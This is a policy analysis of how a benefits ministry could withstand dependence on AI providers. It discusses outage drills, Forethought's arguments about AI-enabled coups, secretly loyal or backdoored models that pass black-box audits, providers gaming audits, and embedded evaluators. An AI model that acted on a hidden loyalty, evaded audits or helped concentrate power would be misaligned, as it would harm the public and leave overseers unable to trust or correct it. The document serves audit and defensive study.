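| What stops | List each service and when someone noticed | Claims at three vendors at once; appointment letters two hours later, though the register didn't list them |
| What degrades | Time the manual work and recheck 100 of the day's decisions | 80 minutes per claim instead of 60; nine errors instead of the usual five |
| What switches unannounced | Ask vendors which model handled each request | The claimants' chatbot moved to an untested model |
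| How long recovery takes | Count the days until the backlog is back to normal | A little over four days |

Provider A's models normally decide about 2,190 claims a day. At 80 minutes each, 60 caseworkers working seven hours can decide 315, so about 1,875 claims are left over. The time to clear them is

backlog ÷ spare daily capacity

If the agents can handle 20 per cent more than their usual load, they clear about 440 extra claims a day and catch up in a little over four days. If they can handle 5 per cent more, they need about 17 days. The increase from five errors to nine is more than chance usually produces, so staff should check more of the day's decisions.

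Even if the ministry manages a day without the provider, it may not manage nine months, because staff can get through one day by working late and postponing training, holidays and difficult cases. One team should therefore work without the provider for a whole week to test whether its speed and accuracy drop.

In later drills, the ministry could copy the real cases by switching off only the newest model, cutting off one vendor, or leaving the model running without its tools. It could also double the price on paper and ask the finance office what it would cancel. The ministry can then replace its guesses for f and T in the backlog formula with measurements, and use them to decide how much notice to demand in its contracts and whether to keep a model on its own machines as a fallback.

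## When a provider's leaders intend to take control

A drill prepares a ministry for a provider that withdraws its service, but a company whose leaders wanted power over a state would keep its service cheap and reliable while more and more decisions came to depend on it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest argument that this could leave a handful of people, or even one person, in control of a country. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI.

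A coup goes much further than capture. A provider could capture a benefits office without commanding soldiers and with less powerful AI than a coup would require, so some of the obstacles that make a coup unlikely don't protect a ministry.

### The premises and the evidence for them

Rulers have always needed soldiers, tax officials and clerks to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. Forethought argues that AI systems that obey one person could replace them, and that the same could happen inside an AI company. In one of its scenarios, a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers argue that these would slow the work. The system then accepts orders that a human engineer might have refused or reported, including orders to tamper with the next model.

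A plotter wouldn't have to replace everyone. In the AXRP podcast episode *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained that military coups tend to succeed once soldiers believe they will. A tenth of the forces may be enough if the rest do nothing.

AI has only partly replaced human review in public administration today. Nevada's referees still sign every ruling, but Abu Dhabi apparently renews routine licences without anyone looking at them. A coup would require AI to replace soldiers and police, or at least stop them from intervening, whereas capture only requires that no official properly examines the decisions the provider wants to change.

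Forethought also argues that a company could hide whom its AI serves. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a hidden loyalty as intentional, which excludes the mild and probably accidental preference for Anthropic that Betley and colleagues found in Claude models. In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors thought such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that putting a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very hard.

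The evidence has become more worrying since then. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) says that open-weight models can already be trained to have hidden loyalties that tests of their answers alone don't reveal. It also mentions a leading commercial model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That isn't evidence of a plot, and somebody noticed it. For the premise to hold fully, a company would have to hide a loyalty from its own staff and from everyone who later examines the model.

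Kwon and colleagues classify hidden loyalties by how often a model acts on them and how much discretion it has. A model with the narrowest kind responds to one trigger with one fixed action, while a model with the broadest kind assesses every situation and chooses how to help whoever it is loyal to. A narrow loyalty would be harder for a ministry to catch by sampling decisions. If the loyalty altered one claim in 10,000, it would affect 80 of the 800,000 claims that provider A's models decide each year. Staff who recheck 100 claims a week would come across an altered one about every two years.

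The same model weights handle every claim, so a bias in them will recur even if the model remembers nothing from one case to the next. That danger exists even if "loyalty" is the wrong word for it. The discussion around *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) includes the objection that the word fits language models poorly, because software built on them lacks a person's continuity.

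Finally, a few people would need much better AI than everyone else. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and that companies used new models internally for months before releasing them. Those leads are far too short for a coup. But if AI began to do most AI research, a lead of a few months might grow into an enormous gap in ability. Executives could cite security to keep the best system to themselves, and the researchers it had replaced would no longer have access. A government could create a similar gap by merging the leading AI projects into one.

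### How likely Davidson thinks it is

Davidson gave his most specific estimate in a July 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent over 30 years, compared with about 2 per cent from existing political trends without AI. He expected AI to keep improving quickly while companies and the executive branch remained poorly constrained. He also saw a risk in the next five years but gave no figure for it.

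He told AXRP that his 10 per cent was "very made up". He gave perhaps 40 per cent to each of two uncertain steps, roughly that a leader does something drastic and that the plan then works. Multiplying these gives 16 per cent, not 10. He also said it might be right to add the risk from companies to the risk from heads of state. If each were 10 per cent and they were independent, the chance of at least one takeover would be 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, he declined to name a figure but said he couldn't confidently put the risk below 1 per cent.

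We can learn little from these numbers except that someone who has studied the problem takes it seriously. They also include coups by presidents, so the risk from a provider is an unknown part of the total.

Davidson expects the danger to emerge and pass within about four years, possibly with no election in that time (The Cognitive Revolution). The yearly risk during those years would be higher than if a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over 30 years, which would be about 0.35 per cent a year. Safeguards that take several years to become law would have to exist before that period begins.

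### Objections to the argument

Many employees would have to stay silent for such a plan to succeed. If each of k people would report it with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − r)ᵏ

With r = 0.1 and 50 people, this is about 0.5 per cent. If AI replaces 48 of them, it rises to 81 per cent. So this objection is strong today, but it weakens as AI takes over the work.

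The formula makes large teams look safer than they are, because colleagues influence one another. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers built software that cut cars' emissions during tests and let them pollute on the road. He thinks people reach that point through small steps that each seem defensible. Still, the fraud came out, and some of those responsible went to prison. The number of people a plot needs also depends on what the plotters want to change. Training a leading model involves many people, but somebody at xAI got around the company's review and edited Grok's prompt in the middle of the night.

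A hidden loyalty would also leave evidence. Davidson told AXRP that somebody could invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the weights. A president who openly makes AI obey him doesn't run that risk, and Davidson considers the company's route technically harder. He adds that armed forces will probably use hundreds of specialised systems, and that a general model might be unable to subvert them all without contractors noticing. That obstacle does not protect a ministry whose claims agents run directly on the provider's model.

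Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that company leaders might be too afraid to try to take control, because an AI that can deceive auditors on its maker's behalf may be deceiving its maker too. Davidson replied that the company could have better tests than outsiders and might trust the results. But he accepted that a plotter would need to get the system into wide use faster than rivals, and that a company worried about losing control of its AI would hesitate to do that.

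Competition between providers seems a more dependable protection. Davidson thinks even two independent companies would bring much of the benefit, because each one's AI could examine the other's for hidden loyalties and a government could let one company's system shut down the other's. Competition works less well if the leading company keeps its best models to itself for six months or a year, and it doesn't protect a ministry that buys from only one provider.

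States also have police, courts and the power to seize a company. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much pressure a government can apply, but even the Pentagon gave itself months to stop using Claude. A government that relied on one provider for its benefits, taxes and policing might not dare to act against it. Davidson also expects the danger to be ambiguous (80,000 Hours). Nobody would be sure whether a hidden loyalty existed, and people who profited from the system would defend it. Smaller countries have even less power over a provider, since a country like Albania can cancel a contract but can't seize a company in California.

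A government strong enough to control its provider could misuse the same systems. Davidson told AXRP that it might be legal under current US law to program military robots simply to obey the president. Civilian offices have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI would let a government use those powers selectively against opponents.

Forethought therefore opposes merging the leading AI projects into one unless other risks make it necessary. Davidson also says a government can forbid an AI system to help anyone seize power without gaining the right to direct it (The Cognitive Revolution). Forethought hoped that companies could in turn restrain governments through their terms of service, which a government can't change on its own. That safeguard looks weaker than it did in 2025, because the Pentagon has since excluded Anthropic for insisting on its terms.

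Rob Wiblin, the interviewer at 80,000 Hours, suggested that stopping one group might only leave the opportunity to another. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution published, Davidson argued that this opportunity need not last, because a coup could become impossible, unless most people wanted it, once AI systems that maintain the balance of power are in use throughout the economy, government and armed forces. He told Wiblin that a takeover probably won't happen. Power is still widely distributed, and almost everyone, including most employees of AI companies, would lose from a takeover by a few, but people have to use their power while they still have it. He is also sceptical that AI could persuade anyone of anything, since people tend to rely on sources they have trusted for years.

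### Controls inside the company

*AI Integrity* (2026), which lists the people and groups that might tamper with a model, describes insiders as limited by their own access and expertise and facing criminal prosecution if caught. That description fits an engineer with a grudge better than a chief executive, who can demand more access and assign experts to the work. Prosecution is also uncertain. Forethought warns that inserting a hidden loyalty may not be illegal in itself. A company's controls therefore have to constrain its most senior people.

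| Control | Whom or what it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second person must approve each change | An employee acting alone | Two people who collude, or an executive who appoints both |
| Logs of who used or changed what | Anyone who fears discovery | Abuse that nobody looks for, or entries that someone deletes |
| A fingerprint of the finished weights | A later change to the weights | Anything already in the weights, and changes to prompts or filters |
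| Protection for staff who report abuse | A group with one unwilling member | One person working only with AI |

Review isn't enough if an employee can get around it, as at xAI, so the software itself should block a change until a second person has approved it. Reviewers also need to see the complete text that will reach the model. Someone who looked only at new edits to Grok's prompt could have missed the old instructions that came back into use in July 2025.

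Forethought recommends that different teams control different stages of development and that several people review all the code. As Davidson pointed out on AXRP, the team that trains a model also shouldn't have access to the code for its tests, because the team could then prepare the model to pass them.

Logs are useful only if someone reads them and knows what each employee is supposed to be doing. Research on detecting sabotage can look much like sabotage, so Forethought suggests comparing the logs with each employee's official duties. It also suggests having more people approve work that uses a lot of computing power. The company could store a second copy of the logs with an outside body, so that an executive couldn't delete the only record.

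To make a fingerprint, the company runs the weights through a formula that produces a short code. Changing even one weight gives a different code, so anyone who holds the original code can check whether the file has changed. Forethought recommends storing the code in several places. The code is of little use to a customer that reaches the model over the internet unless an independent inspector can check the machines that answer the customer's requests.

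Employees who report abuse need a secure channel and protection from retaliation. Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts could partly replace the staff who might once have spoken up, but the company trains the system that sends them. Keeping people in charge of each stage of development, even after AI could do the work, seems the better protection, though it is expensive and competitors may not do it.

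### Rules that a company writes for its own model

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, and train the models to follow them. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

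The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. OpenAI also promises there not to let anyone use its models to erode participation in civic life. But the document ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of developers and users. Anthropic's rule deals more directly with a company that orders its own model to help it gain power.

Either company can rewrite its rules. Forethought argues that removing an established safeguard is still harder than never adopting it, because others may resist. It adds that a leader will struggle to justify removing a rule that has few drawbacks. Many leaders might also seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. These arguments apply better to a leader who drifts towards taking control than to one who has planned it from the start.

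Davidson thinks drift is the more likely danger. He described to 80,000 Hours a leader who keeps trying to double their influence and considers taking control only very late. Early signs might be that the company fails to report an impressive new capability, writes the model's rules so that the model ultimately obeys a small group, or starts an undisclosed lobbying project. Each could have an innocent explanation. For instance, a company might say that a few people need special authority over the model to stop it in an emergency.

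A company can also keep its published rules unchanged but use different ones. One of the lines xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July 2025 didn't appear in its published prompt history. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A public body that buys a special version should ask which rules the provider used to train it.

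Even a rule that the company sincerely intends may not work. Anthropic tells Claude not to favour the company, yet Betley and colleagues found that Claude models sometimes did. A ministry could keep a dated copy of the provider's rules and test whether an agent follows them. For example, it might give the agent closed complaints about the provider, then repeat them with a rival's name substituted. Any difference in treatment would give the ministry something specific to raise with the provider, though equal treatment would not rule out a narrower loyalty.

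### Government AI that follows the law

Forethought proposes that AI in government should follow the law and serve the official purpose of its institution, whoever gives the order. Under this proposal, if a minister told the AI agents that handle benefits claims to reject every claim from a district that had voted for the opposition, the agents would refuse. Military AI systems would refuse illegal orders to take part in a coup, and no single person could command enough of them to carry one out.

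The main difficulty is deciding who interprets the law when it is unclear. Forethought considers three possibilities and finds a danger in each. If AI follows what the people who wrote its rules meant, those people gain power that nobody can see in the text. If it follows a court or committee, that body could use the AI to take control. If it uses its own judgement, somebody may find a loophole that it accepts. An AI could instead predict what judges would decide if they acted in good faith, but Filan objected on AXRP that good faith is hard to define. Forethought recommends that developers test the rules on a very large number of unusual cases, which would help but can't cover every case.

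Filan also worried that perfect obedience to the law could make countries too rigid. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and an AI administration that always enforced the law might have prevented that break. In an authoritarian state, systems that follow the law would enforce unjust laws without the reluctance that officials sometimes show. Davidson agreed that this was a problem. Once AI runs a country's government and armed forces, he said, its training will already have determined what it does in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody chose that behavior.

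A benefits office faces easier questions, because it has written rules and claimants can appeal. An agent that notices an instruction conflicts with the law can stop and pass the case to an official, which is safer than resolving the conflict itself. The official also needs to see the instruction that caused the conflict. If the warning goes only to the provider, the provider could delete it and leave the instruction in place.

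A model's obedience to the law offers less protection against a provider that wants to tilt decisions. Suppose provider A tells its model to be slightly stricter about missing medical evidence. In a borderline case the law may allow either a grant or a refusal, so the model can follow the instruction without breaking any rule.

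## Checking what the model is and whether it has changed

When a provider's instruction breaks no rule, the ministry can discover it only by examining the model. An audit can check whether the model is the one the provider promised, whether it has changed since the last audit, and whether it has undisclosed aims. A model can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a provider might serve exactly the promised model, unchanged for a year, with a hidden loyalty dating from its training.

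How much an auditor can learn depends on access. Anyone who uses a model can collect its answers. Some APIs also return token probabilities. A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one, and the probabilities reveal small differences that don't show in the text. For a closed model, only the provider and the people it gives access to can see the weights and the training records.

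| Question | Answers only | Probabilities too | Weights | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the promised model? | Yes, with a trustworthy copy for comparison | Yes, with stronger evidence | Yes, if these weights really serve the customer | Not needed |
| Has it changed? | Yes, against its own earlier answers | Yes, even after tiny changes | Yes, by comparing fingerprints | May explain the change |
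| Does it have undisclosed aims? | Rarely, if the aim is narrow | Probably no better | Sometimes | May show where an aim came from |

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek gave the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock gave none. Cai, Shi and colleagues also note in the paper that several providers had removed or restricted a related feature after researchers used it to work out more than the API was meant to show. A public body whose tests rely on token probabilities could therefore find that it can no longer run them.

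### Is it the promised model?

Asking the model what it is provides little reliable evidence. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually identify their family and developer, but gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5 per cent of the time. A system prompt could also make several of them answer that they were another company's model.

A better test compares the model's answers with those of a copy that the auditor trusts. This matters most for open-weight models run by a hosting company, because the host can save money by answering some requests with a smaller or older model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the host and many from the trusted copy, scores them all, and notes where the host's answer ranks. If the models are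 the same, the host's answer is equally likely to have any rank, so ranks that bunch together across prompts suggest a different model. The test did better than two older ones in all of the paper's experiments, but the host and the trusted copy used the same settings in each.

Honest hosts choose their own settings and often don't document them. They may vary the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, discourage repetition or add a default system prompt. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that tolerates these differences. It works as follows:

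1. Send 200 ordinary prompts to the host and keep one answer to each.
2. Run every answer through a local copy of the promised model and measure how surprising the model finds it.
3. Find the temperature at which the answers are, on average, as surprising as the model's own would be. This absorbs settings that affect all the answers together.
4. Count the answers that are still very surprising.
5. Flag the host if the count is higher than honest settings would normally produce.

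The measure of surprise for one answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the local copy gives to the token at position t, Hₜ is the value it would have on average if the copy were writing, and σₜ² is its variance. An answer counts as very surprising if z is above 3. To set the limit in the last step, the researchers generated honest answers under 16 to 19 different configurations and took the strictest requirement among them. Depending on the model and the type of request, the test tolerated between five and eight such answers out of 200.

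Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that appeared honest and ran one of two open-weight models. The false-alarm rate was below 1 per cent for most services and at most 6.9 per cent. They then simulated hosts that answered 10 per cent of requests with a substitute model. The test had at least a 69 per cent chance of flagging the substitution in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Zhu and colleagues' test and an older one detected none of the 10 per cent substitutions when adapted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, but Mei and colleagues had made those adaptations themselves.

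All three weak results involved the previous release of the same model. The test detected the substitution 33 per cent of the time in one combination, 42 per cent in another and never in the third. Sending 400 requests raised the first two rates to 62 and 71 per cent but didn't help with the third. The old release is an obvious choice of substitute for a host that already has it running, so a pass from this test is weaker evidence than it appears from the overall figures.

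A ministry shouldn't accuse a host after a single alarm either. At a false-alarm rate of 6.9 per cent, monthly tests of an honest host have about a 58 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. The ministry should repeat the test with new prompts before it confronts a host.

Both tests need the promised model's weights, and the providers of closed models don't release them. A customer can compare two services that offer the same version, such as the provider's own API and a cloud company's. But if the provider supplied the files for both, matching answers show only that the two services run the same model, which may not be the promised one.

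Secure hardware could give stronger proof of which model is running. Some chips have a sealed area that can sign a statement of which program and weights it has loaded, and a customer could compare this with the fingerprint of the promised model. Cai and colleagues consider this promising, but it works only if the provider adopts it. It also would not show whether the promised model was a good one.

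### Has the model changed?

A change test doesn't need the weights, because the model's own earlier answers serve as the reference. The invented ministry could run one with 500 closed claims:

1. Fix the text of the claims, the instructions and the settings.
2. On the day it accepts the model, send each claim ten times and store the answers with the date and version name.
3. Do the same a few days later, before any announced update, to see how much the answers normally vary.
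4. Send the claims again after every update, and on some random dates in between.
5. Compare the new answers with the stored ones.

Staff choose something they can count, such as the share of refusals. They then shuffle the old and new answers to each claim, split them into two groups and calculate the difference between the groups. They repeat this a thousand times to find how large a difference chance alone would produce. If fewer than 50 of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, something has probably changed. If the two batches from before the update differ by just as much, the service is unsteady and the ministry needs a stricter limit.

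Measuring only how often a model refuses would not detect a change in the reasons it gives. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, instead compare two batches of text on features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. For each feature, they plot the share of texts in each batch that score below any given value, then measure the largest gap between the two curves. This was enough to tell different language models apart, but most of those models are now obsolete, and the task is easier than detecting a light retraining of one model.

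Testing many features also produces false alarms. With 20 features and a 5 per cent limit for each, we should expect one alarm even if nothing has changed. Dima and colleagues use a standard correction that divides the limit by the number of tests, which would lower it to 0.25 per cent for each of the 20 features.

More sensitive tests look at single tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that records the token probabilities an API returns. The method can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model and usually takes many steps. It has to allow for noise, because the probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same.

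Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from answers alone. They look for prompts where the model is torn between two or more equally likely next tokens, and they found such prompts easily for most of the services they tested. A small change in the weights tips the balance. The odds between two tokens are

e^(Δ/T)

where Δ is the difference between the model's raw scores for them and T is the temperature. Suppose the scores are equal and an update moves them 0.2 apart. At a temperature of 1 the favoured token goes from 50 to 55 per cent, which is hard to notice. At 0.1 it goes to 88 per cent. Chauvin and colleagues report that their method costs about a thirtieth as much as existing ones.

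A test this sensitive would be cheap enough to run every day, but it wouldn't show whether a change matters. Running the same weights on different software can also alter the answers. The ministry could run the 500 claims whenever the daily test detects a change. It also needs to run them on a regular schedule, because a filter that affects only housing claims might not change the answers to the daily prompts.

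A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model, a tactic that Cai and colleagues list as a threat. The ministry's test cases should therefore look like real claims, with names and other identifying details replaced, and arrive through the vendors' ordinary accounts over several days. Some cases should be new each time, because the provider's machines have already seen the old ones.

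### How many cases the ministry needs

Suppose the model refuses 10 per cent of claims and an update raises this to 12 per cent. If the ministry compares one set of claims from before the update with a different set from after it, the number it needs on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real rise. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.12, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 3,840.

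Provider A's models decide that many claims in less than two days, and counting refusals doesn't require an official to recheck anything. But the claims themselves change. If a factory closes or a new form confuses people, refusals may rise although the model is the same. The ministry would also need far more cases to notice a smaller rise, about 14,750 on each side for an increase from 10 to 11 per cent.

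Running the same claims through both versions removes the differences between claims. Only the claims whose outcome changes then matter. If b is the share that the new version newly refuses, c is the share that it newly grants, and d is b − c, the ministry needs about

n = 7.85 × (b + c − d²) / d²

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, calculated before rounding. If 3 per cent of claims change to a refusal and 1 per cent change to a grant, the refusal rate rises by the same two points, but about 780 claims are enough. The saving depends on how consistent the model is. If it often decides the same claim differently from one day to the next, b and c might be 6 and 4 per cent, and the ministry would need about 1,950 claims. If the two decisions on each claim were completely unrelated, the formula would again give 3,840.

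The old version doesn't have to be running still, as long as the ministry stored that version's decisions on those claims. This is a good reason to record the baseline on the first day, before anyone suspects a problem.

A rise in the overall rate is also easier to detect than a rise in one group's rate. A provider could make the model stricter with one group and more lenient with another, so that the overall rate stayed at 10 per cent. To check each of ten groups for a two-point rise, with the false-alarm limit divided by ten, the ministry would need about 6,500 different claims per group before the update and as many after it. Collecting these could take months for a small group, so rerunning the same claims after the update is often the only practical method.

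### What a published system prompt proves

xAI has published system prompts for Grok since May 2025, and Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat app. Anyone can search them for instructions that favour somebody, and see when the company says it made each edit. If the company is later found to have used a different prompt, it will have trouble claiming a misunderstanding.

But readers can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use, as the line missing from Grok's published prompt history in July 2025 showed. Answers that fit the published prompt are weak evidence that it is in use, because a different prompt could produce the same answers to the questions people happened to ask. Even if the published prompt is accurate, the provider could have changed a filter or retrained the weights.

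For open-weight models, tests can sometimes show that a host has added something. Mei and colleagues examined one service that openly adds its own system prompt, and their test flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. The test can't reveal what the prompt says, or even that a prompt caused the difference. To check a closed model's prompt, somebody would have to see the complete text that reaches the model on the provider's own machines, preferably at times the provider doesn't know in advance.

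### Looking for aims that nobody has disclosed

Narrow hidden loyalties have been hard to find from outside, as Lamerton and Roger showed in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026).

Auditors with internal access have done better. Lamerton and Roger describe an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which some teams gave models hidden objectives and other teams, with different amounts of access, tried to discover them. Teams could recover hidden objectives using tools that analyse the activity inside a model, but asking the models directly never worked under realistic conditions. The tools separate this activity into patterns that people can try to label. An auditor might notice that a pattern connected with a certain company becomes active when the model assesses an unrelated claim.

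If somebody deliberately trained a model to favour a person, records of the training examples or scoring rules may show it, even if the finished model hides it well. Lamerton and Roger had a second AI model read samples of training data, and it could pick out the suspicious examples even when they were a small part of the whole, though less precisely as they became rarer. This method needs complete records, and the people who added the loyalty might control them.

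These exercises are easier than a real audit because the organisers know that there is something to find. A clean result should reduce suspicion but not end it. Nobody knows the true figures, but suppose one model in a hundred had a hidden loyalty and an audit would find 70 per cent of those loyalties. A clean audit would then lower the chance that the audited model had one from 1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

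A public body can inspect the weights of an open-weight model itself, but with a closed model it depends on people whom the provider lets in. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned in May that governments may soon be unable to verify safety claims rigorously without deeper access, including when they buy AI for high-stakes uses.

### Evaluators inside the companies

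In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same at OpenAI and give them "employee-like access". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

Both companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. As late as 5 October, they wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Both face a real difficulty, because the details of how a company trains its model can be commercially valuable and also necessary for judging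 the model's risks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

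Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

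OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts | Narrower than METR had proposed |
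| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can use some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). This is far more access than customers get, but it isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist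 yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote of asking colleagues why auditors still had to negotiate for access that Altman had already promised, and getting no good answer.

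The evaluators have one important protection, which is that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. A public body reading such a report should start with what the evaluators couldn't check.

Inside access has already produced some results. METR (2026) reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. METR also published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. But access doesn't guarantee enough time. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company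 in July, had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

The larger problem for a ministry worried about capture is that none of the evaluators' published plans lists hidden loyalty to the provider as a target. In its project at OpenAI, Apollo is studying whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions. A model that quietly favoured its provider because the provider wanted it to would be carrying out those intentions, so it could pass. Evaluators with access to training records might still discover such a loyalty. Public bodies could ask evaluators to look for it, and could offer them closed cases in which the provider has an interest, since METR's team at Anthropic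 can't look at customers' data.

The ministry also needs to know whether the evaluators examined the model it uses. Their report should include the fingerprint of the weights and list the prompts and filters that were in place. Apollo's team will be at OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI may well release a new version before the report appears. The ministry would then have to run its closed claims on both versions to judge how much of the report still applies.

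## Using several providers

A second provider can make up for some of what audits miss. Staff can compare two models' answers to the same claim, and if they stop trusting one model, they can move the work to the other. How much this helps depends on how the ministry combines the providers and how often their models make the same mistakes.

### Four ways to combine providers

To compare costs, suppose that provider A's model decides all of the hypothetical ministry's million claims a year. Any model costs 50 cents per claim, so the ministry pays $500,000 a year. Suppose also that every available model gets 10 per cent of claims wrong.

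The ministry could send half of the claims to provider B. The fees stay the same, and provider A can then alter at most 500,000 decisions. Splitting the claims also helps staff notice a change if they assign them at random. Both halves then contain similar claims, so a change in the claims themselves should affect both providers. If refusals rise from 10 to 12 per cent at only one provider, staff could notice within about three days, once each provider has decided the roughly 3,840 claims needed for the comparison. A ministry that sends disability claims to one provider and housing claims to another can't make this comparison. Agents that share notes or queues also need to be tested together first, since some agents in the mixed town of Emergence World behaved worse than they had among their own kind.

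Three providers' models could instead decide every claim separately, with the ministry following the majority. This triples the fees to $1.5 million but stops many wrong decisions before they reach a claimant. No official has to step in, because three yes-or-no answers can't tie. If two models refuse a claim for different reasons, though, the ministry still has to choose which reasons go in the letter.

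With two providers, one provider's model can decide each claim and the other's can check it, while an official settles any disagreement. If each model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, exactly one is wrong in 18 per cent of cases (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so officials would have to review 180,000 claims a year. At Nevada's ten to thirty minutes per review and $50 an hour, that would cost $1.5 million to $4.5 million, more than the models cost. The checking model should decide the claim without seeing the first model's draft, because otherwise it may simply approve the draft.

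Checking a random tenth of the claims costs a tenth as much, but staff need longer to notice a change. If provider A alters one decision in a hundred, the share of checked claims on which the models disagree rises from 18 to about 18.7 per cent. That adds 14 disagreements a week, which is less than the 17 by which the weekly count typically varies by chance. Over thirteen weeks it adds about 180, three times the typical chance variation for that period.

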